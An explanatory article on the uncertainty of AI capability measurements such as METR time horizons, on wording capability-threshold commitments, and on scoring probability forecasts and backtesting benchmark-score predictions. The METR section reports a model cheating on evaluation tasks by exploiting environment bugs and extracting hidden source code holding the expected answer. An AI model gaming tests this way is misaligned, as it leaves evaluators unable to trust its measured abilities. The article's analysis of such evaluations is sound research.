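The interval around a model's time horizon stays fairly narrow while the model fails many of the longer tasks, since the failures show where its success rate drops. In January 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to establish an upper limit. Only 31 of the tasks take people 8 hours or more, METR has measured human times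 for just 5 of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

A question asking whether Opus 4.6 could complete a full working day's task (8 hours) half the time would have resolved as yes, because the estimate was 12 hours. But the interval around that estimate extends well below 8 hours, so the evidence for that answer is weak. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors had already warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

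### Choices that move a time horizon

In a March post, METR (2026) tested how much its time-horizon estimates depend on its own methodological choices. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, below the 8-hour threshold. Most of the fall comes from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, so a few tasks can have a large effect on estimates at the top of the suite. The high scores seem genuine, since Anthropic said it had not trained on these problems and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

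Failures on easy tasks can also affect the measured horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so removing them made it drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

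METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. A question settled using METR's February figures might have had a different answer a few weeks later, without any new tests.

In January METR revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because instructions were confusing, a task was easy to exploit or its scoring had errors. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which put it above a 3-hour threshold five months after its release. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

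Errors in a benchmark are especially troublesome when the threshold is near the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of the tasks in a test reject correct solutions. A model that solves 94% of the sound tasks will score 89%, just short of a 90% threshold, until somebody repairs or removes the faulty tasks.

METR found that reasonable changes to its curve-fitting usually left the horizon inside the published interval. For most models, the largest source of uncertainty is the selection of tasks, which the interval already accounts for. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception because it cheated so often, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

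METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting those attempts as successes gives a horizon above 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

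METR has since changed its tasks again, in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should help METR find where the strongest models start to fail, but a forecast made for the old suite may then be resolved using results from a new one. Some of the open-ended work needs human judgment, so its scores depend on the judges as well as the model. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

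### What to fix in advance

Any of these choices can decide whether a close result crosses the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold has to make them before the result is known. The developer could word its promise about the hacking test like this: "We will add the safeguard if the model solves at least 50% of the 400 tasks in version 2 of the test. We will average the score over five attempts at each task, using the better of two named harnesses and at most $20 of computing per attempt. Confirmed cheating will count as failure, and only results available by 31 December will count."

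Specifying the version number prevents later repairs to the tasks from changing the outcome. A developer that wants to benefit from repairs can instead allow those made by the cut-off date and ignore later ones. Stating the number of attempts and requiring their results to be averaged prevents the developer from publishing only its luckiest run. The budget has to be stated together with the harness, since a cap that is ample in one harness may be too low to finish the test in another.

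Cheating is the hardest item to write a rule for. Counting it as failure is clear enough for a forecasting question if the question also specifies who decides what counts as cheating. But in a test of hacking skill, a model that breaks into the test environment to find the answers has shown some of the ability the developer is worried about. The developer could calculate the score twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success, and add the safeguard if either result reaches 50%.

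The promise should also cover cases where no result appears. METR doesn't measure every model, and in August 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Some evaluations also don't suit the purpose. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five tasks related to AI research and said the work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

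Even with all this settled, the score will be noisy. With 400 independent tasks, the standard error at 50% is at most 2.5 points, so a model that scores 49% may well be able to solve more than half of such tasks. A forecasting question can still resolve on the measured score, because forecasters need a definite answer. A developer that cares about the model's underlying ability could keep a buffer of two standard errors here too, and add the safeguard once the score reaches 45%.

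## How forecast accuracy is scored

The result of the hacking test can't show by itself whether 58% was a good estimate of the chance of crossing the threshold, so a score for probability forecasts has to be averaged over many questions. It should also reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score that does this a proper scoring rule.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

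The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 58% scores (1 − 0.58)² = 0.1764 if the model crosses and 0.58² = 0.3364 if it doesn't. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 58% forecasts come true 58% of the time, the expected score is

0.58 × 0.1764 + 0.42 × 0.3364 = 0.2436

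Someone who knows nothing can say 50% every time and score 0.25 on every question. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of crossing the threshold beats that score by only 0.0064.

Exaggerating a forecast quickly removes its advantage over saying 50%. If the true chance is 58% and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is 0.2436 + (q − 0.58)². It is lowest when q is 58%, which makes the Brier score proper. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.258, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%, and anyone who says more than 66% would do better on average by saying 50%.

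The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 58% scores 0.545 if the model crosses the threshold and 0.868 if it doesn't. If 58% is the right probability, the average is 0.680, compared with 0.693 for always saying 50%. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for confident mistakes. A forecaster who says 99.9% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.998, just under the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer bet.

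The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ on questions with three outcomes, such as whether a model will be below High, at High or at Critical. In MacKay's football example, one person gives a win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the first person gets the better Brier score, although the second gave the win a higher probability, because the Brier score also depends on how each person divided the remaining probability. The second person gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With only two outcomes, both scores rank the person who gave the actual outcome the higher probability first.

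### Scores for distributions and rates

A forecast of the test score contains more information than the chance of crossing one threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole distribution by adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast chance that the result will be z or lower, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the result was z or lower and 0 otherwise.

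Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer gives the model a 42% chance of scoring 48% and a 58% chance of scoring 55%, and the model scores 49%. For any threshold between 48% and 49%, the developer gave a 58% chance of crossing and the model crossed, so the squared error is 0.1764 over a width of 1 point. For any threshold between 49% and 55%, the forecast was also 58% but the model fell short, so the squared error is 0.3364 over 6 points. At all other thresholds the developer was certain and right, which adds nothing. The total is 0.18 + 2.02, or 2.2 points.

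For a point forecast, the CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the result, so a point forecast of 52% would score 3 points here. A bell curve centred on 52% with a standard deviation of 9.5 points would score 2.6. Over many forecasts with errors of that size, the bell curve would average 5.4 points and the point forecast 7.6, so forecasters score better when they state their uncertainty correctly.

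Misbehaviour rates need a score for counts. The binomial negative log-likelihood, which Williams and colleagues chose in advance for their main tests, applies the logarithmic score to the number of cases found:

−ln[C(N, K) × r^K × (1 − r)^(N − K)]

N is the number of replies checked, K is the number that contain the misbehaviour, r is the forecast rate, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K replies out of N.

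Suppose graders find 20 cases in 100,000 replies. A forecast of exactly 20 gets a log-likelihood penalty of 2.4, a forecast of 10 gets 6.3 and a forecast of 40 gets 8.6. The two wrong forecasts have the same multiplicative error of 2, but the penalty is larger for the one that is too high. The same multiplicative error also adds a much larger penalty when the behaviour is common. If the true count is 2,000 and the forecast is 1,800, the multiplicative error is only 1.11, but the penalty is 10.9 higher than for a perfect forecast, compared with 6.1 higher for the forecast of 40. In an average over many categories, a small multiplicative error on a common behaviour can therefore outweigh a large one on a rare behaviour.

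### Calibration and discrimination

If half of all models cross their thresholds, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which ones will cross. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the models that do cross.

The Brier score measures both at once. MacKay sets out the standard way to split it, which groups questions by the probability the forecaster gave. With signs that make lower scores better,

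Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of all questions that end in a crossing. Resolution, the part that measures discrimination, is the average squared difference between each group's share of crossings and f. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its share of crossings, so a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero.

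Two forecasters each answer 100 questions about whether a model will cross a threshold, and half of the models do. The first forecaster gives a 58% chance on 50 questions, where 29 models cross, and 42% on the other 50, where 21 cross. Her score is 0.25 − 0.0064 + 0 = 0.2436. The second forecaster sorts the questions into the same two groups but says 90% and 10%. His discrimination is identical, but his score is 0.25 − 0.0064 + 0.1024 = 0.346, much worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% throughout.

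If the second forecaster keeps records, a user can easily correct his later forecasts by reading his 90% as 58% and his 10% as 42%. The corrected forecasts will score as well as the first forecaster's. This correction can't help the person who always says 50%, because his forecasts don't distinguish more likely outcomes from less likely ones.

### Skill relative to a baseline

A skill score compares a forecaster's average score with that of a baseline:

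skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

The calibrated forecaster who says 58% has a skill of 2.6% against a baseline of always saying 50%, while one who says 85% has a skill of 49%. Both could be using the same method, with the same typical error of 9.5 points, if the first is forecasting models expected to land 2 points above the threshold and the second is forecasting models expected to land 10 points above it. A set with many near-threshold questions therefore produces poor raw scores even if the forecasting is as good as it can be.

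On lopsided questions, a forecaster can get a low Brier score without forecasting well. If only one model in ten crosses the threshold, someone who says 10% every time expects a score of 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on those questions has done worse than that simple rule, although 0.10 looks far better than 0.2436.

The no-change baseline is easy to beat when the result will fall close to the threshold. After a score of 45%, it amounts to forecasting a 0% chance of crossing 50%. If the real chance is 58%, its expected Brier score is 0.58, much worse than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. A harder baseline to beat is the share of similar past questions in which the threshold was crossed.

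Dividing by a baseline doesn't make scores on different sets of questions comparable. MacKay points out that the division also rescales differences due to skill, and he concludes that there is no fair way to compare forecasters from different tournaments. The safest comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100%, always saying 50% scores 50%, and a forecaster who says 58% for events that happen 58% of the time scores 50.6%.

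### How many questions it takes to show skill

Suppose each event has a 58% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 58% beats one who always says 50% by 0.0736 when the event happens and loses by 0.0864 when it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.0064 per question, but the standard deviation is 0.079, about twelve times as large. After 20 independent questions, the forecaster who always says 50% still has a 31% chance of being ahead.

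A common standard is to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a test that wrongly reports one 5% of the time. The number of questions needed is then roughly

(2.8 × 0.079 / 0.0064)² ≈ 1,200

where 2.8 is the number of standard errors that this standard requires. The logarithmic score gives almost exactly the same answer, so a change of scoring rule doesn't help. Larger margins do, as rough figures for a calibrated forecaster with an error of 9.5 points show.

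| Forecast minus threshold | Chance of crossing | Expected Brier score | Skill against always saying 50% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 58% | 0.244 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 5 points | 70% | 0.210 | 16% | 170 |
| 10 points | 85% | 0.128 | 49% | 40 |

Showing only that the forecaster picks the right side more often than a coin would takes about 300 questions. The Brier comparison needs four times as many because a forecast of 58% scores better than 50% only if the favoured side comes up more than 54% of the time. The comparison therefore requires distinguishing 58% from 54% rather than from 50%, and halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

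Using the actual test scores, instead of only whether each result crossed the threshold, further reduces the number of results needed. If results fall an average of 2 points to the predicted side of the threshold, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, about 180 are enough to detect the shift.

AI forecasting has few questions to score. The survey that Epoch AI analysed, for example, asked about five benchmarks. On five independent questions with a true chance of 58%, someone who always gives the likelier side 100% has a 30% chance of beating the calibrated forecaster. Prizes make this worse, because a proper score encourages honesty only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay warns that a forecaster in second place near the end of a winner-takes-all tournament has reason to exaggerate and hope for luck. When he was leading such a tournament, he made his forecasts more cautious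 than his actual beliefs to protect his position.

Even hundreds of questions may fail to separate good forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which AI systems forecast world events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the best systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in earlier tournaments. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large would arise by luck 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with parity but don't prove it. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the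 comparison relies on a statistical adjustment.

When many forecasters are tested at once, a few will look skilled by luck. If 527 forecasters were exactly as good as a baseline, about 26 would appear different from it at the 5% level. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) allowed for this when comparing ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the market prices they had been given, and found that none had beaten the price.

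### When questions are not independent

All these sample sizes are valid only if the questions are independent. One unusually strong model may beat the forecasts on ten benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who expected slower progress would then be wrong on all ten for the same reason.

The correction for related tasks also works for related questions. If each release has m questions and their score differences have a correlation of r, the release counts as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent questions. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, each release counts as 1.8 independent questions. The 300 questions needed to show that a forecaster does better than a coin flip would then become 1,650, spread over 165 releases. Nobody knows the right correlation for AI benchmarks, but even at 0.2, each release would count as fewer than four independent questions.

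Some questions are related by design. If forecasters estimate the chances that a model will pass 50%, 60% and 70% on the same test, a single result settles all three. ForecastBench collects eight forecasts on each question drawn from a dataset, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. It also includes questions about pairs of events, some of them strongly linked, such as a recession and a stock-market record. Its questions are spread over many subjects, which makes them less dependent on one another, but there are still far fewer independent tests than forecasts.

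Forecasts also overlap in time. If a forecaster predicts a score one year ahead and does so every quarter, each forecast shares three quarters of its news with the next. Economists compare forecasters with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by its standard error. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give a version for forecasts k periods ahead, in which the variance is

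γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁)

γ₀ is the variance of the score differences, and γ₁, γ₂ and so on measure how strongly differences one, two or more periods apart move together. With a long series this works well. With only a handful of model releases there is too little data to estimate the γ terms, and the best an evaluator can do is treat each release as one case.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to ask who predicted an event only after it has happened. If evaluators look only at cases where something extreme occurred, a forecaster's best strategy is to always predict an extreme. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and introduce it with the L'Aquila earthquake. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after they had failed to warn the public of the earthquake. The country's supreme court acquitted them three years later.

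The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes to show that scoring only the largest ones can favor the worse forecaster. One forecaster makes the best possible forecast from the information available. The other, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to that forecast, where the standard deviation of the outcome is 1. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, it is 2.12 for the good forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. These outcomes are large partly because of luck, which a good forecast leaves out, and the extremist's upward bias happens to bring the forecast closer to them.

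The same thing happens with thresholds. In the earlier set of 100 questions, an alarmist who says 95% every time has a Brier score of 0.0025 on the 50 questions that ended in a crossing, while the calibrated forecaster scores 0.2436. Over all 100 questions, the alarmist scores 0.4525. After a model unexpectedly passes a dangerous capability level, someone who had predicted a crossing for every model would look like an excellent forecaster.

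Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can mislead with real data too. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the most extreme tenth of quarters, the model that had done best overall fell behind a much simpler one. All four also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, though the current quarter should be easier to predict.

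*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives an example from supermarkets. Even a perfect forecast of an item's average sales is always above zero, so it will be too high whenever the item sells nothing on a given day.

Selecting cases because the result was close to the threshold is the same mistake. Among models that end up within a point of the threshold, even a good forecaster will have picked the wrong side about half the time, because small, unpredictable differences decided those cases. Williams and colleagues' separate results for rates that turned out to change by a factor of at least 1.5 need similar care, because selecting rates that changed puts a no-change baseline at a disadvantage.

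### Scoring a region fixed in advance

An evaluator who cares mostly about results near 50% might multiply each forecaster's score by a weight that depends on the outcome. Lerch and colleagues explain why this fails: the forecaster can then improve the expected score by exaggerating the chance of outcomes with high weights, so the score is no longer proper. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, put the weight on the thresholds instead:

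threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The evaluator chooses the weight w(z) before seeing any results, and every case counts, wherever its result falls.

Suppose w(z) is 1 between 45% and 55% and 0 elsewhere. If the model gets 49%, the developer's two-value forecast still scores 2.2 points, because all of its errors lie inside that range. If the model gets 75%, the ordinary CRPS is 21.2 points but the weighted CRPS is only 1.2. The forecast was far too low, but it favoured the correct side of the 50% threshold. If the evaluator shrinks the range to that single threshold, the score becomes the Brier score for crossing it.

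In the simulation, a weighted score restricted to the high outcomes restored the correct order, giving the good forecaster 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. Weather researchers use the same approach. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) weights thresholds rather than quantiles (positions within the forecast distribution) because weighting thresholds focuses the evaluation on particular outcomes.

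However, no weighting method can make up for a shortage of questions. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecaster was superior. When few or no results land in the chosen region, the forecaster who gave that region the lowest probability can get the best weighted score, even if that forecast is wrong. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* reports that its own method of focusing a score on a region is better at detecting the superior forecaster, so the choice of method may matter.

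Grouping cases by the forecast is simpler and also safe. Tichy recommends collecting forecasts with similar values and comparing them with the average outcome. The evaluator could take every forecast between 0 and 4 points above its threshold and count how many models crossed. If the forecasts are unbiased and the typical error is 9.5 points, about 58% of the models should cross. With 20 independent cases, anything from about 36% to 80% would be consistent with that. With 100 cases, the range is still 48% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from coin flips.

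## Backtests of methods that predict benchmark scores

The developer's 58% chance of crossing the threshold is based on an RMSE of 9.5 points, which Pimpale and colleagues measured for one forecasting method on one set of models. Other methods have smaller or larger errors, and a method's error in real forecasts may differ from its error in backtests. One way to compare methods is by the forecast margin each needs to pick the right side of a threshold nine times in ten. By the crossing formula, that margin is 1.28 times the RMSE, or about 12 points for an RMSE of 9.5.

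### From a release date to a score

The method behind the 9.5-point figure has two steps. The forecaster first plots the general capability of past frontier models against their release dates, draws a straight line through the points and extends it to a future date:

capability = c × date + d

An S-shaped curve then turns that capability into a benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × capability + b))

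The forecaster chooses c, d, a and b to fit the scores of past models. The curve is S-shaped because a weak model solves almost none of the tasks and a strong one solves almost all of them, so scores rise fastest in between.

Pimpale and colleagues used two measures of general capability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating depends on which opponents it beats. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between models.

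The developer might have arrived at 52% as follows, using invented figures. Its last model has an Elo rating of 1380 and scored 45% on the hacking test. Frontier ratings have been rising by 56 points a year and the next model is due in six months, so its forecast rating is 1408. The test's fitted curve has a = 0.01 and reaches 50% at a rating of 1400. The forecast score is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−0.08), or 52%.

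If the rating turns out to be 40 points higher or lower than forecast, the score will be about 62% or 42%, an error of 10 percentage points. If the forecast score is instead 90%, the same rating error gives a score of 93% or 86%, an error of only 3 or 4 percentage points. The error is smaller because the slope of the curve is a × p(1 − p), where p is the score. The slope is largest at 50% and falls to about a third of that at 90%.

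Thresholds near the top of the scale are no easier to forecast, because the flat part of the curve shrinks the margin along with the error. With a typical rating error of 40 points, a forecast must be about 51 rating points from the threshold, wherever the threshold is, to predict the correct side nine times in ten. Around a threshold of 50%, that means a forecast of at least 62.5% or at most 37.5%. Around a threshold of 90%, it means at least 94% or at most 84%. A margin of 4 points near the top can therefore give as much confidence as 12 points in the middle. The margins below use an error averaged over many benchmarks, so they are too small for thresholds on the steep part of a curve and too large for thresholds near its ends.

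Pimpale and colleagues recount that Finnveden extrapolated from GPT-3's results in 2020 to estimate how later models would do on language tests. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, related scores to training computation and found that performance was predictable when averaged over many tasks but not on individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) then showed that one component accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, which is why a single capability measure works. Their method can predict a new family of models only after someone has run members of that family on several benchmarks, which limits its practical use for forecasting. Owen and Ruan and colleagues also predicted the performance of the average model, whereas a threshold usually concerns the best one.

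### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best model's score. Each uses either release date or training computation to predict the score, either directly or by first predicting Elo or PC-1. They adjusted the computation figures because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on more data than is efficient. The adjusted figure is the least computation that would have produced an equally good model.

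The test data covered 38 models with Elo ratings and scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. This expanding window ensures that each prediction is for models released after those used for fitting. The researchers measured error only on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored.

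| Method | RMSE on frontier models | Forecast margin for nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Date, then PC-1, then score | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Date, then Elo, then score | 9.5 points | 12 points |
| Computation, then PC-1, then score | 10.5 points | 13.5 points |
| Computation to score | 11.9 points | 15 points |
| Date to score | 12.5 points | 16 points |
| Computation, then Elo, then score | 19.7 points | 25 points |

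Release date predicted scores better than computation overall, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. The published forecasts use the second-best method, which relies on Elo ratings, because these are public for almost every frontier model and the scores needed to calculate PC-1 often aren't.

In a separate test, they checked the S-curve alone by giving it each later model's actual capability instead of a forecast. The RMSE was still 8.0 points with Elo and 6.8 with PC-1. This test covered all models, not only frontier ones, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that much of the error comes from the S-curve step. Even a forecaster who knew the next model's Elo rating in advance would need a margin of about 10 points.

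The ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table. Few models are at the frontier in any period, and the researchers skipped any group that contained none. If the 9.5-point figure came from ten independent errors, the true typical error could be from about 7 to 17 points, and the margin for nine in ten from 9 to 21, so the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 points would mean very little. The lowest of six noisy errors is also likely to be low partly by luck.

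All the models in the data scored between 23% and 38% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so no sensible forecast could have missed by much. The published forecasts involved jumps such as 35% to 85%, and predicting those is a different task from forecasting within such a narrow range. On the hardest maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 1% and its predecessor Qwen2-72B at 38%, which looks more like a scoring error than a loss of ability.

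### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues applied the date-and-Elo method to three benchmarks for AI agents. Their data ended in December 2024, so their forecasts for January 2026 looked about a year ahead. Epoch AI has since compiled the best published results as of the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Best result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | high | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
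| SWE-bench Verified | low | 54% | 80.9% | 27 points too low |
| Cybench | high | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench | low | 55% | 82% | 27 points too low |
| RE-Bench | low | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The two high-elicitation forecasts have an RMSE of 12 points, compared with 9.5 points in the backtest. These results are consistent with the backtest, since an error of 16 points or more would occur about 9% of the time if the true typical error were 9.5 points. But they are weak evidence for it, because two errors of this size are compatible with a typical error of anywhere from 6 to 76 points.

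The 27-point errors are nearly three times the backtest figure, but they come from comparing forecasts for one setup with results from another. The low-elicitation forecasts predicted scores in the researchers' own simple harness, which gave the model three tools and at most 50 messages. The best published results came from developers who had worked hard to raise their models' scores. A fair check would run the best models of January 2026 in the researchers' harness.

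The effect of elicitation was already visible in the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. That 29-point difference is three times the backtest error. If a threshold applies to a fully elicited model, a developer who extrapolates from quick internal tests could therefore forecast a score far below the actual result, even if the capability trend holds perfectly.

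Elicitation may also explain part of the 16-point error on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues noted that few people had yet tried to get high scores on it, so their "high-elicitation" data probably fell well short of what the models could do. Another possible cause is that the best Cybench score in their own harness was 20% (8 of 40 tasks), and a forecaster with data only from the flat bottom of an S-curve has to guess where the steep part begins. The method also ignored gains from longer reasoning, which may have added to the error. The results don't show how much each factor contributed.

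The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, which may be partly because the fitted curve levels off at 100%. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. If 7% were impossible to solve, a model that solved 87% of the rest would score 81%. This calculation is rough, because a curve fitted with a lower ceiling would also have a different shape. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held scores down to 80%, and suggests that chance may have played a part. The models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so for the forecast to be right, a single model would have had to solve as many problems as all of them combined.

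On RE-Bench, the forecast was below the expert level of 1, but Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. It passed the expert level about a year before the best guess of Pimpale and colleagues, though still within their 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues had said that their forecast might be too low because METR had put little effort into elicitation for the scores they used. The RE-Bench curve has a maximum of 1.67, so the error of 0.40 is about a quarter of the scale, similar to the other two low-elicitation errors.

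### Predictions from training data and computation

Besides a model's release date, its developer knows its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and can extrapolate the loss from small models to large ones. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve, but test scores are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. A margin of error that covers nine in ten results on one set-up may therefore be useless on another.

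More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual pieces of text. Across 66 tasks, its mean absolute error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve. If the errors follow a bell curve, the nine-in-ten margin is 1.6 times the mean absolute error, or about 3 points for the network and 6 for the S-curve. That is far better than anything in the table of six methods, but the task is easier. The network was trained on models whose developers had released many intermediate versions, and it uses the earlier scores of the model it is predicting, so it can't tell a government what an unannounced model will score next year.

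Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated, for each amount of training computation, a ceiling that 98% of models' scores would not exceed after fine-tuning and other adjustments. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard maths problems and 42% on GPQA. They fitted these curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's, using thousands of models that anyone can download. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

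If a threshold is at or above the ceiling, this method can forecast without any margin that a model will stay below it, because more than nine in ten later models stayed below the ceiling. That forecast is reliable only for a model drawn at random from the same population. A leading developer is trying to be in the top 2%, and the ceiling does not show how likely that developer is to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of computation that occurred in both periods, so the test shows how well the curves hold up over time but not how well they extend to larger models.

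Maths was the main exception. In a related analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the 98% ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard maths problems between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Within a few years, a forecast based only on model size would have been wrong about nearly any threshold on the maths test.

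### One capability scale for many benchmarks

PC-1 stops being useful once models reach the top of the benchmarks that go into it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models were tested on more than one benchmark, a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025 even if no benchmark was run on both.

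Epoch AI publishes a version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It also provides a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. A forecaster can extend the index to a future date and use the curve to convert it into an expected score. This is the same two-step method, with more of the middle step already supplied.

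Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has grown by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also found signs that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecaster who missed such a change would be 0.34 units too low after one year. On a benchmark with an α of 3 (an invented value), a model forecast to score 50% would then score 73%. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend from September 2024, their forecasts were slightly too low over the following year. They chose that date as close to a worst case because it fell just before the first reasoning models appeared.

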